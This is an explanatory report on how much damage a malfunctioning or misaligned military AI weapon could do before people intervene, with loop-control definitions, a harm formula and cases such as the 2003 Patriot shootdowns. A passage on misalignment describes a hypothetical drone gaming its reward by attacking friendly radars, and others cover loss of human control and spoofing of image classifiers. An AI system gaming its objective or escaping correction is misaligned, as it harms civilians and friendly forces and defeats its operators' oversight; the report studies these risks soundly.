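# Misbehaving Military AI: How Much Damage It Could Do Before Humans Intervene

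## What does it mean for a military AI to go wrong?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to find targets, steer drones and missiles, plan operations and, in some weapons, choose what to attack. When it fails, a weapon that chooses its own targets can keep attacking the wrong ones until it runs out of ammunition or somebody stops it, whereas a rifle that jams just stops working. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) uses the term "damage potential" for the harm such a weapon could do before a person can take corrective action. Most concern is about tactical systems, which find, choose or attack targets. Errors in software that only advises matter here when they reach people who use force.

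### Which weapons count as autonomous

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, and the International Committee of the Red Cross define it in similar terms. Sensors pick up features such as heat, movement or shape, and software compares them with a target profile that people defined beforehand (Outlook India, 2026). The soldier who launches such a weapon knows what kind of target it will attack, but may not know which one, or when and where.

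A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous, because a person flies it over a link and decides when it fires, even if software helps with navigation. In last-mile autonomy, a person picks the target and software steers the drone through the final seconds, staying locked on even if jamming cuts the link. Ukraine's defence ministry tested AI guidance in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Each drone had to detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle, lock on from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry said that a human makes the decision to use the technology, which is a weaker assurance than saying that a human picks each vehicle.

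Other military AI gives people information instead of steering a weapon. Journalists have reported that two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel, generate and rank possible targets for a person to approve. The Israeli military disputes this and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

The line between last-mile autonomy and full target selection is thin, and the same hardware can fall on either side of it. The Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. So a missile that an operator fires at one column of tanks is semi-autonomous, even if its software chooses which tank to hit. If the operator sends the same missile into a valley to find any tank of that model, it is autonomous.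 Investigators may have to recover the software from the wreckage to learn which kind of weapon it was.

### Who can stop it

Soldiers and analysts describe human control by a person's position relative to the "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. Scharre's example is a hypothetical weapon, a drone that hunts enemy radars by their transmissions.

With a human in the loop, the drone stops each time it finds a radar and attacks only if the operator approves. With a human on the loop, the drone attacks each radar it finds while the operator watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can observe the drone and correct it in time. The operator learns what it attacked after the mission and can fix a fault only before the next one.

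Scharre calls these arrangements semi-autonomous, supervised autonomous and fully autonomous operation. The Department of Defense counts the supervised drone as an autonomous weapon too, because the drone does not need permission to attack. Outlook India points out that the loop terms are not agreed legal categories, and that what matters in practice is whether an operator can step in before an attack. A weapon can also change category in mid-flight. If the enemy jams the link an operator uses to supervise a drone, the human is out of the loop from that moment, even if the drone is officially classed as supervised.

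A human in the loop cannot always call off an attack. The Department of Defense classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, although nobody steers them after launch. A weapon can also be fully autonomous without anything resembling general intelligence. Scharre's example is the Harpy, a munition with the narrow task of circling over a wide area and looking for radars to attack.

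### What counts as a failure

The Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects "that commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of US operations. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

The test, then, is whether a weapon attacked what people meant it to attack. A weapon can work exactly as designed and still produce an unintended engagement, for instance when a civilian radar fits its target profile. It can also fail badly without hurting anyone. The department defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets.

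It lists about a dozen causes of failure, from coding errors to decoys. Most fit under four headings. Misalignment, which the list does not name, is a fifth.

A malfunction is a failure to work as designed because of a fault in hardware, software or sensing. A large modern weapon almost certainly has some software faults. Scharre cites estimates that the software industry averages 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and that rigorous testing has in some cases cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines of code. Even at the lower rate, it would have 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though presumably most would never affect a mission.

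Some failures come from situations that the designers did not foresee. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line and all their onboard computers shut down. Nobody had caught in testing how the software would react to the crossing. The failure caused no unintended engagement, but Scharre reports that the aircraft were nearly lost. The incident could also be called a coding error, so these categories overlap.

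Enemies can deliberately cause failures by breaking into a weapon's software, feeding it false data (spoofing) or exploiting behaviour they have learned to predict. An enemy who knows which signals a radar-hunting drone targets could put a decoy transmitter beside a hospital, and the drone would attack the decoy even though all its components were working properly. Enemies could also fool image recognition. Scharre describes an experiment in which neural networks, programs that learn from large sets of examples, identified images that looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with over 99.6% confidence. A commander would struggle to predict such a mistake because a human lookout would not make it.

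Operators also make errors. Someone who enters the wrong search area could send the drone over friendly radars. The Department of Defense lists faulty interaction between human and machine as a separate cause of failure, which would cover an operator who thinks the drone needs approval to attack when it is set to attack without it.

A misaligned AI competently pursues a goal that differs from the one its operators intended. If engineers train the drone with a reward for every radar that stops transmitting, it could learn to attack friendly radars as readily as hostile ones, because both raise its score. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish misalignment from what they call "pure malfunctions", and argue that malfunctions might occur even if researchers solved alignment.

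Some of the software that Russia puts on drones is a narrow classifier, trained to recognise a single class of object. It can mistake one thing for another, but it is hard to see what it would mean for it to pursue a goal of its own. Misalignment becomes a more plausible explanation for failures as militaries give software broader instructions and leave it to work out the steps.

### Why armies delegate anyway

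The most immediate reason is that Russian and Ukrainian forces jam radio signals so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target. A drone that works without a radio link avoids this jamming and does not give away its operator's position.

Militaries can also get round the problem without delegation. Russia moved early to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and later to mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. But onboard software is cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module from $150 that adds a camera and target lock to other makers' drones. According to the company, which has an interest in selling it, the module raises hit rates two to five times and adds 10% to 20% to the drone's cost.

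If the operator sees the target before jamming cuts the link, jamming is an argument only for last-mile autonomy, in which the drone guides itself to a target the operator has chosen. If the link fails earlier, the operator can't designate a target, and the army has to either waste the drone or let it choose its own target. Jamming therefore gives armies a reason to delegate to the drone while also removing the operator's means of stopping a mistake.

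Speed is an older reason to delegate. A salvo of missiles can arrive faster than a crew could approve each interception. The Department of Defense therefore exempts supervised autonomous weapons from its special senior review when they defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they fire at materiel and not at people. This is an easier case for delegation because the weapon has a narrow task and a person is watching.

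American planners now apply the argument from speed more widely. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new text describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. It also says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine is about the future, but it envisions less human control than the official described.

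One person can fly one drone by hand, perhaps a few, but armies want to launch hundreds. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed what it said was a single soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones, which could plan their own flight paths under jamming. Nobody has independently verified the claim. If it is roughly right, the soldier must have been giving orders to the group rather than steering each drone. The drones may not have chosen their own targets, but the soldier would have had very little attention for any one of them.

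### What is in service in late 2026

Last-mile autonomy is routine on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Ukraine's newer interceptor drones automate much of the hunt for incoming Shahed-type attack drones, though the ministry says the operator selects the target and orders the attack.

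Drones that choose their own targets have begun to appear. The best-documented case is a Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, which killed three civilians. The evidence comes from wreckage and from Ukrainian officials and specialists who spoke to the New York Times, and Russia has not publicly confirmed their account. The drone's computer was a consumer module that sells for as little as $249, so cost is unlikely to keep other forces from copying the design.

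Larger machines are at an earlier stage. On June 17, 2026, the US Air Force ordered two competing models of uncrewed jet into production, to fly alongside crewed fighters. It wants more than 150 by the end of the decade, at around $30 million each. By late September it had received its first two for experiments, and it describes them as semi-autonomous. Their level of autonomy may change during their service life, since the Air Force can load new tactics as a software update, and one of the models has already switched between two companies' autonomy software in mid-flight.

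The United States is also creating an organisation for such weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on September 30. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes it as part of a shift from costly conventional platforms to cheaper autonomous ones. The target date for its initial operating capability is October 1, 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, artillery and other fires by fiscal year 2028. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also ordered an update to the rules in Directive 3000.09 within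 90 days.

### How likely, how bad, how long

In arguments about the danger of these weapons, people are often answering different questions. One person may mean that failures are rare while another means that a single failure could be terrible, and both can be right.

Scharre defines risk as the probability of a failure together with its consequences, and he treats the time until somebody corrects the system as a main factor in those consequences. Stix and colleagues, who write about AI in general, leave out probability and classify loss-of-control scenarios by severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Distinguishing probability, severity and persistence is useful because different measures reduce each one. Better testing makes a failure less likely, a smaller warhead makes each wrong attack less harmful, and a reliable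 link to an attentive operator can shorten the failure.

How long a failure lasts depends on more than whether there is an off switch. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides the working part of control into sensing, decision-making and intervention. A supervisor must notice that the drone is attacking the wrong radars, decide to stop it and have a way to do so. If any of these steps fails, the attacks continue. The paper also argues that people can lose control to AI far below the level of superintelligence, which would include a drone that hunts radars.

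Likelihood is probably the hardest of the three to estimate. The US Air Force's Office of the Chief Scientist concluded in a 2015 report, which Scharre quotes, that autonomous software has too many possible states to test them all. In war, an enemy is also looking for the states that the testers missed. Severity and duration are easier to limit in advance. A commander who doesn't know how often a drone will misidentify a radar can still know how much explosive the drone carries and how long it can stay in the air.

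## What determines how much damage one failing weapon can do?

Scharre names five factors that determine how much damage a weapon could do: its inherent hazard, intervention time, attack speed, magazine depth and geographic reach. Intervention time runs from the weapon's first wrong action until it can do no further harm, and magazine depth is the total ammunition it carries.

### The five factors

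Inherent hazard is the harm that could result if a system does its task wrongly. It depends on both the task and the surroundings. A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one armed with a taser, and one that targets people is more hazardous to civilians than one that targets only tanks or radars. To show the effect of surroundings, Scharre compares a self-driving car on a closed track with the same car in a crowded street. Similarly, the same drone can have a low hazard over open sea and a high one over a city.

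Correcting a failing weapon takes time because data has to reach the operator, who then has to realise that something is wrong and work out what to do. If the weapon is out of contact, the operator can't correct it, and the failure continues until the weapon runs out of ammunition or fuel, or finishes its mission and returns.

How much damage a weapon does during that delay depends on how fast it attacks. Scharre, again using a car as the example, writes that an attentive person with a brake pedal can stop a slow car before it does much harm, but that giving an inattentive person the wheel in dense traffic at highway speed is "merely the illusion of control". A supervised weapon that attacks faster than its operator can react has the same problem, even if the operator has a working stop button.

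The amount of ammunition a weapon carries limits how many times it can attack. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of ordnance could do far more damage than a small drone with a pistol, even if nobody can supervise either. The area a weapon can reach affects how many wrong targets it could come across. Scharre pointed out in a commentary for the think tank CNAS (2023) that the Pentagon's original directive on autonomous weapons required a limit on how long they could operate, and that the 2023 revision added a limit on where.

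He also adds up the damage potential of all operating weapons of one type, because copies can share a flaw. The arithmetic is easier to follow with a single weapon.

### The same error in four weapons

Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars, two real and two hypothetical. All four could use the same seeker (the sensor that finds the target) and the same targeting software. Suppose the software in each one mistakes friendly or civilian radars for enemy ones.

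The first is the HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile), which American aircraft carry. It steers towards radar emissions using a fixed antenna in its nose, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AGM-88 HARM*. It flies for about four and a half minutes. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* puts its range at about 55 miles, while the Air Force Armament Museum's *AGM-88 HARM* lists "30+ miles". The museum's page also lists the warhead's weight as 143.5 pounds (65 kg).

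Nobody steers a HARM after launch, but it endangers a friendly radar only if that radar lies within the seeker's view during the short time the seeker is active. If the missile hits the wrong radar, the crew can choose not to fire another.

Some of this protection comes from the crew. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes missiles that lock on after launch. The missile flies to a point in space and turns on its seeker, and the pilot has to arrange the shot so that only the intended targets are in view when it does. A pilot who fired towards a mixture of friendly and hostile radars would lose much of this protection, even with the same missile. Engineers can also add protection. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AGM-88 HARM* reports that the manufacturer, Raytheon, began converting HARMs in 2013 to a version with better satellite and inertial guidance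 and a lower risk of collateral damage.

This kind of control does not require a short flight. A cruise missile can fly for several hours, but Scharre and Horowitz still class it with weapons whose targets a person has chosen, because it usually goes to a location that somebody picked before launch. The relevant period is how long a weapon is free to choose its own targets.

The Harpy, an Israeli munition, spends most of its flight circling in search of radars. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), says on its product page that buyers can launch it without knowing where the target is. In 2016 Scharre gave its endurance as over two and a half hours, about 33 times the HARM's flight time. More recently, CEPA, a think tank that studies European security, and Palladyne AI's sales page *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* have both given its endurance as up to nine hours, which would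 be 120 times the HARM's flight time. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) advertises longer range and extended loitering but doesn't give a number.

A Harpy destroys itself when it attacks, so like a HARM it can hit at most one wrong radar. The targeting error is more dangerous in a Harpy because the munition searches a larger area for longer, so it is more likely to find a radar it will misidentify. The operator can stop launching after a mistake but may be unable to recall the munitions already in the air. If a crew has launched six and the first hits a friendly radar, the other five may keep searching for hours with the same faulty software.

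CEPA argues that the Harpy's behaviour is still predictable, because it attacks only radars within an area and a range of radio frequencies that its operator selected, although a risk of collateral damage remains. These limits rule out most of the world's radars, but not a civilian radar in the same area and on the same frequencies.

Scharre's third weapon is a hypothetical radar-hunting drone with a human in the loop. Like the Harpy, it searches a wide area, but it carries several missiles and returns to base. Before each shot, it asks an operator for approval, and the request might include an image of the target and its surroundings. If the operator approves a friendly radar by mistake, the drone fires one missile and then has to ask again. Scharre therefore judges that its damage potential is limited, like a HARM's, despite its range and ammunition. He assumes that the operator gets enough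 information to make a real decision. An operator who approves everything the drone proposes would not limit the damage.

The fourth weapon is the same drone without the request for approval. It can attack one wrong radar after another until it runs out of missiles. Scharre suggests that such a drone might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and roam over thousands of miles. The software error is the same as in the HARM, but it can now cause several wrong attacks, far apart, before anybody knows about the first.

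With the less constrained weapons, people also can't check the specific target before launch. A crew firing a HARM can consider whether that particular radar is in a town, but someone launching a Harpy, or the drone that needs no approval, can judge only whether attacking radars in the area is acceptable in general.

IAI sells a smaller munition, the Mini Harpy, that can operate either with a "man in the loop" or fully autonomously, and that can abort an attack. IAI's brochure, *Mini HARPY* (2025), presents the human role as a way to avoid collateral damage. The brochure and IAI's product page both list a 7 kg warhead and a range of 100 km, but the brochure gives an endurance of one hour and the product page at least 80 minutes. Choosing fully autonomous operation leaves the warhead and range unchanged but removes the person who could have refused a wrong target.

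Some weapons search for targets other than radars. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes a loitering munition that flies to an area, turns on its seeker and looks for Russian tanks with an image classifier trained on pictures of them. A farm vehicle gives off no radar signal that could attract a Harpy, but a poor classifier might mistake it for a tank. The same area could therefore contain more false targets for this weapon than for a Harpy.

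In this comparison, Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean both the chance of a wrong attack and the maximum number of wrong attacks. The Harpy is more likely than the HARM to make a wrong attack, but each can make at most one. The drone that needs no approval can make more than one. A single munition launch can also produce several wrong attacks, because some American bombs release submunitions, each with its own seeker, to hit a chosen group of tanks.

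### A simple model

Scharre lists his factors without combining them in an equation. The following one is this report's own simplification:

**harm = h × min(M, r × T)**

Here h is the harm from each wrong attack, M is the number of munitions aboard, r is the number of attacks per minute and T is the intervention time in minutes. With unlimited ammunition, the weapon would make r × T attacks before somebody stopped it. "Min" means the smaller of the two quantities in the brackets, since the weapon stops attacking when somebody halts it or when it runs out of munitions, whichever comes first. Reach affects the result through r, because a weapon that covers more ground may find targets more often, and through h, because it affects who is nearby.

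An imaginary drone carries eight missiles (M = 8) and attacks once every two minutes (r = 0.5). Each attack causes three casualties (h = 3), and the fault makes every attack wrong. These numbers and the response times below are invented.

| Human role | Intervention time | Attacks if ammunition were unlimited | Actual wrong attacks | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves each attack | Halted after the first error | 1 | 1 | 3 |
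| Operator supervises and can halt the drone | 6 minutes | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| No link to the drone | 120 minutes | 60 | 8 | 24 |

In the first row, the operator wrongly approves one attack, sees the result and refuses the next. The drone cannot fire again without permission, so the casualties are the same whether the operator needs one minute or twenty to understand what happened. This is the main advantage of approval over supervision, under which the drone goes on attacking while the supervisor hesitates. If the operator trusts the software and keeps approving attacks, the casualties rise towards 24, as they do without a link.

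In the third row, the drone runs out of missiles long before the two hours are up. It has eight and fires one every two minutes, so they last 16 minutes (M / r). Each minute of delay during that time adds 1.5 casualties (r × h), and any further delay adds none.

If an engineer restores the link after 20 minutes rather than two hours, the drone still causes 24 casualties. Cutting the time from 16 minutes to 6 would prevent 15 of them. An army could therefore spend a great deal on faster communications without preventing any casualties, if intervention still took more than 16 minutes.

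The drone's rate of attack changes this threshold. If it attacked four times a minute, its magazine would be empty in two minutes. A supervisor who needed six minutes to intervene would see the same 24 casualties as one with no link to the drone, even though the drone would still officially have a human on the loop.

People have much more time to stop a weapon that attacks slowly. One attack every two minutes is probably too fast for a drone that has to search for radars across a large region. If it found one an hour, eight missiles would last eight hours, and an operator who regained contact after two hours could still prevent six of the eight attacks. At three casualties per attack, that would spare 18 people. The same delay would be too long to prevent any attacks by a drone that fired every two minutes, so the usefulness of a stop command depends on how the response time compares with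 M / r.

The formula can also distinguish the HARM from the Harpy if r is the rate at which the weapon finds wrong targets. Suppose, again with an invented number, that a radar the weapon would misidentify comes into view at random, on average once every five hours of searching. A weapon that searched for the HARM's whole four and a half minutes would have about a 1.5% chance of meeting one. A Harpy would have a 39% chance in two and a half hours and an 83% chance in nine. Each weapon can still make only one wrong attack. The simple formula overstates the Harpy's chances, giving 50% and 100%, because it assumes that attacks come at a steady pace. The 1.5% is also too high for a real HARM, because its seeker is active for only part of the flight and has a narrower view.

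### Where the model gives the wrong answer

The formula wrongly gives zero harm when T is zero. T starts with the first wrong attack, which no response can undo, so the least harm in the example is three casualties. Scharre and Horowitz make the same point about supervised missile defences, whose crews may be unable to intervene before a wrong engagement but can stop the system afterwards. Preventing the first error requires a better weapon, a better decision to launch it or an operator who refuses the target.

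The drone may also run out of targets before it runs out of missiles. If only two friendly radars are within reach, it attacks two and causes six casualties, unless it returns to the same places. The formula therefore needs a third quantity in the brackets, the number of wrong targets available. This number is unlikely to limit the damage much when a drone can roam for thousands of miles, but it could matter more than the size of the magazine in a small patch of sea with one friendly ship.

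Assuming that every attack is wrong is pessimistic, because many faults appear only in certain conditions, such as a particular angle or a particular kind of radar. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2 of their 11 engagements, according to Scharre. The system made serious mistakes even though most of its engagements were not friendly fire. Those engagements involved more than one battery, so the figure is not the error rate of a single faulty machine.

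If one attack in four were wrong, the drone would make two wrong attacks with its eight missiles and cause six casualties instead of 24. However, an operator who sees mostly correct attacks will probably take longer to suspect a fault, and may explain away the first wrong one. With 40 missiles, the same fault could cause 30 casualties over 80 minutes if nobody noticed it. A fault that made every attack wrong would cause only nine casualties if somebody stopped the drone after six minutes. A partial fault can therefore cause more harm overall than a complete one if the weapon carries many missiles.

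The formula also leaves out how often failures happen. Scharre imagines an autonomous weapon that tests have shown to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces in any encounter. It could attack them hundreds of times across the millions of encounters that a major campaign can involve, even though policymakers might reasonably regard it as fairly safe. To estimate the total harm from a campaign, a planner would have to multiply the harm from one failure by the number of failures.

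Casualties at the point of impact are often only part of the damage. The model uses the same h for every attack, but a missile that hits a fuel depot can start a fire that kills more people than the missile does, and the loss of a friendly radar can leave other forces open to air attack. A wrong attack during a crisis might bring retaliation. These harms can grow after the weapon has stopped, so neither M nor T limits them.

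A failing weapon can do harm without attacking anything, although the formula would put that harm at zero. Scharre credits the researcher John Borrie with comparing such a weapon to a mad guard dog that no longer obeys commands. If an armed drone stops responding, nearby forces may have to stay out of a wide area until it runs out of fuel, much as they would with a minefield.

### Weapons with no magazine to empty

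Some weapons, such as lasers, have no fixed number of shots and can fire for as long as they have power and cooling. M then drops out, and the formula becomes harm = h × r × T. In the example, two hours without contact would mean 60 attacks and 180 casualties, compared with 24 casualties for the drone with eight missiles. A faster response also always reduces the harm, because halting the weapon even in the second hour prevents every attack that would have followed.

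In February 2026 the US military fired an anti-drone laser at a "seemingly threatening" aircraft near Fort Hancock, Texas, and mistakenly shot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). The border agency had not told the Pentagon that its drone would be there, according to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*. About two weeks earlier, the border agency had fired a laser near El Paso and hit nothing. CBS News says the target was a party balloon that somebody had mistaken for a drug cartel's drone.

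The two laser shots show why casualties are an incomplete measure of harm. Nobody was hurt, and the direct damage was one drone. But after the shot at the balloon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had not been told of the laser's use, closed El Paso's airspace for a few hours, and airlines cancelled flights in a city of nearly 700,000 people. After the second shot, the FAA closed a smaller area, which did not affect commercial flights. Neither account suggests that software chose the targets, so these are not examples of an autonomous weapon running out of control.

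A laser with an unlimited magazine may still fire slowly. Military officials said in September 2026 that one laser system had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks, or roughly one a day (CBS News, *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*). At this pace a crew would have hours between shots to check what it had hit, and a missile battery that fired its whole load in a minute could do more damage before anybody intervened. The danger would rise sharply if the same laser faced a large swarm, because it would have many more targets and its operators would have a strong reason to let it fire without their approval.

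A jammer acts continuously until somebody turns it off, so counting its attacks makes little sense. If one mistakenly blocks an ambulance service's radio frequencies, its operators would need to estimate the harm per minute and multiply it by the number of minutes. The result would still be rough, because the harm may grow from a nuisance in the first minute to deaths by the thirtieth.

The formula can fit cyber tools even less well, because it assumes that r is constant and that there is one system to stop. A malicious program that copies itself to new machines breaks both assumptions. It attacks faster as it spreads, so doubling the response time can much more than double the damage, and halting the original copy may accomplish nothing.

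Scharre's closest precedent is the stock market crash of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. An early official report blamed an automated program for completing a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours. The report said the program's orders set off other fast trading programs. Later investigations disputed that explanation, and US authorities accused a London trader of manipulating the market, but Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse. The programs had no ammunition to run out of, and they acted faster than the people nominally supervising them.

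Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which automatically halt trading when prices fall too quickly. These shorten the intervention time because nobody has to notice the problem first, and more than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. A laser could have a similar rule that stops it after a set number of shots until a person allows it to continue, which would give it an artificial magazine. Unlike a trading halt, which a stock exchange can impose on all its traders at once, this limit would apply only to the army's own laser, and the enemy's drones would keep coming while it waited.

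## What have automated weapons done when they failed?

Two Patriot engagements went wrong in Iraq in 2003, killing three allied airmen and leading to several official investigations. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, a human must approve each launch (a human "in the loop"), while in automatic mode the system fires unless a human stops it (a human "on the loop").

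In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, thinks this much automation suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which works in lower, more cluttered airspace.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003, the job of Patriot batteries was to stop ballistic missiles, though they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles (such as the HARM), which home in on radars. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon.

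On the night of March 22, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the interceptor killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many models available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a landing jet could meet them. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal.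 Its crew could not see the wider air picture because their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The British board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command's investigation put more weight on the transponder. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within their rules and without negligence (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

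The British summary calls the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning it was working without its usual links to headquarters. The summary attributes the launch to the crew, which would put a human in the loop. The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On April 2, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle from battalion level ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker had no ballistic missile to find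 and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18.

The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, radioed that he had seen two missiles launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* recounts interviews in which his father said the missiles destroyed the aircraft in less than 10 seconds.

Central Command's public summary differs from Hawley's account on some points. According to the summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each report made the others more confident. The newspaper also wrote that the centre ordered the launch. But in the wording NBC News quotes from the summary, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and two missiles then launched, in violation of procedure. This is closer to Hawley's version, in which an officer accidentally set off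 an attack. An Army board thought the officer could still have aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had hit an aircraft.

Each engagement was over within a minute or so, but the underlying problem lasted longer. The second shootdown came about ten days after the first, despite a safeguard that commanders had introduced in between. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The Patriots did not fire again during the war, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to stop.

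Patriot's error rate depends heavily on what one counts. Two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, shot down friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The Defense Science Board points out that with some 60 batteries deployed, there were possibly millions of occasions when a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft. Over the same 30 days, there were nine enemy missiles that Patriot was supposed to engage. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even very rare misidentifications can make up a large share of the shots.

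Patriot's deadliest failure came in the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, when it did not fire at an Iraqi Scud missile that hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Army investigators blamed a timing error in the software, which made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that specialists knew of the flaw and had written a patch. They had not given it priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Damage potential, in Scharre's sense, doesn't capture this kind of harm, because the enemy's missile caused it.

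### The gun at Lohatla

On October 12, 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at the Lohatla training centre. According to the official findings, a broken machine part caused the accident, though people still cite it as a case of a robot turning on its crew.

The first press reports described a runaway robot. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported that the computerised gun swung in a full circle, fired hundreds of shells and stopped only when its magazines were empty, although an officer had tried to shut it down. Engadget's *Software glitch investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident* (2007) said the gun was operating under fully automatic control, which it was not designed for.

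Defence Minister Mosiuoa Lekota's statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007), contradicts most of this. He said eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets. All were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel in place. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung left and one barrel fired a single burst along the line of guns.

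Accounts of that burst disagree. Lekota's written statement gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports him as saying one-eighth of a second. That would mean at least 7,200 shots a minute from one barrel, which cannot be right if the gun fired at 550 a minute, the rate given in the first press report. A later report gives eight shells in two seconds. All these times are too short for a person to have noticed the swing and stopped the gun.

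In January 2008, Lekota announced that a board of inquiry had found a mechanical failure. A connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. The same pin had failed on a gun in another country, and according to Lekota, the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

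The police also cleared the software. Shortly after the accident, Richard Young, the head of a South African defence electronics company, had said he could not believe the fault was purely mechanical, according to a forum post by TJ_Phazerhacki in *Robotic Cannon Loses Control, Kills 9*. After the board reported, he alleged negligence instead. In *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008), he says the evidence suggests the crew's gun lacked end-stops, physical barriers that would have cut its power and kept it from turning outside its firing arc. This explanation is compatible with a broken pin, because the pin could have let the gun swing and missing end-stops could have let it swing too far.

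The board's finding is stronger evidence than the early reports because its technical committee examined the guns and found the same damage in other guns. But the army was investigating its own accident, and "not human negligence" was a convenient conclusion. The sheared pins support the mechanical explanation, though they don't show whether the army should have had a second barrier.

### Phalanx guns

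Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. It can search for, track and fire at a target by itself.

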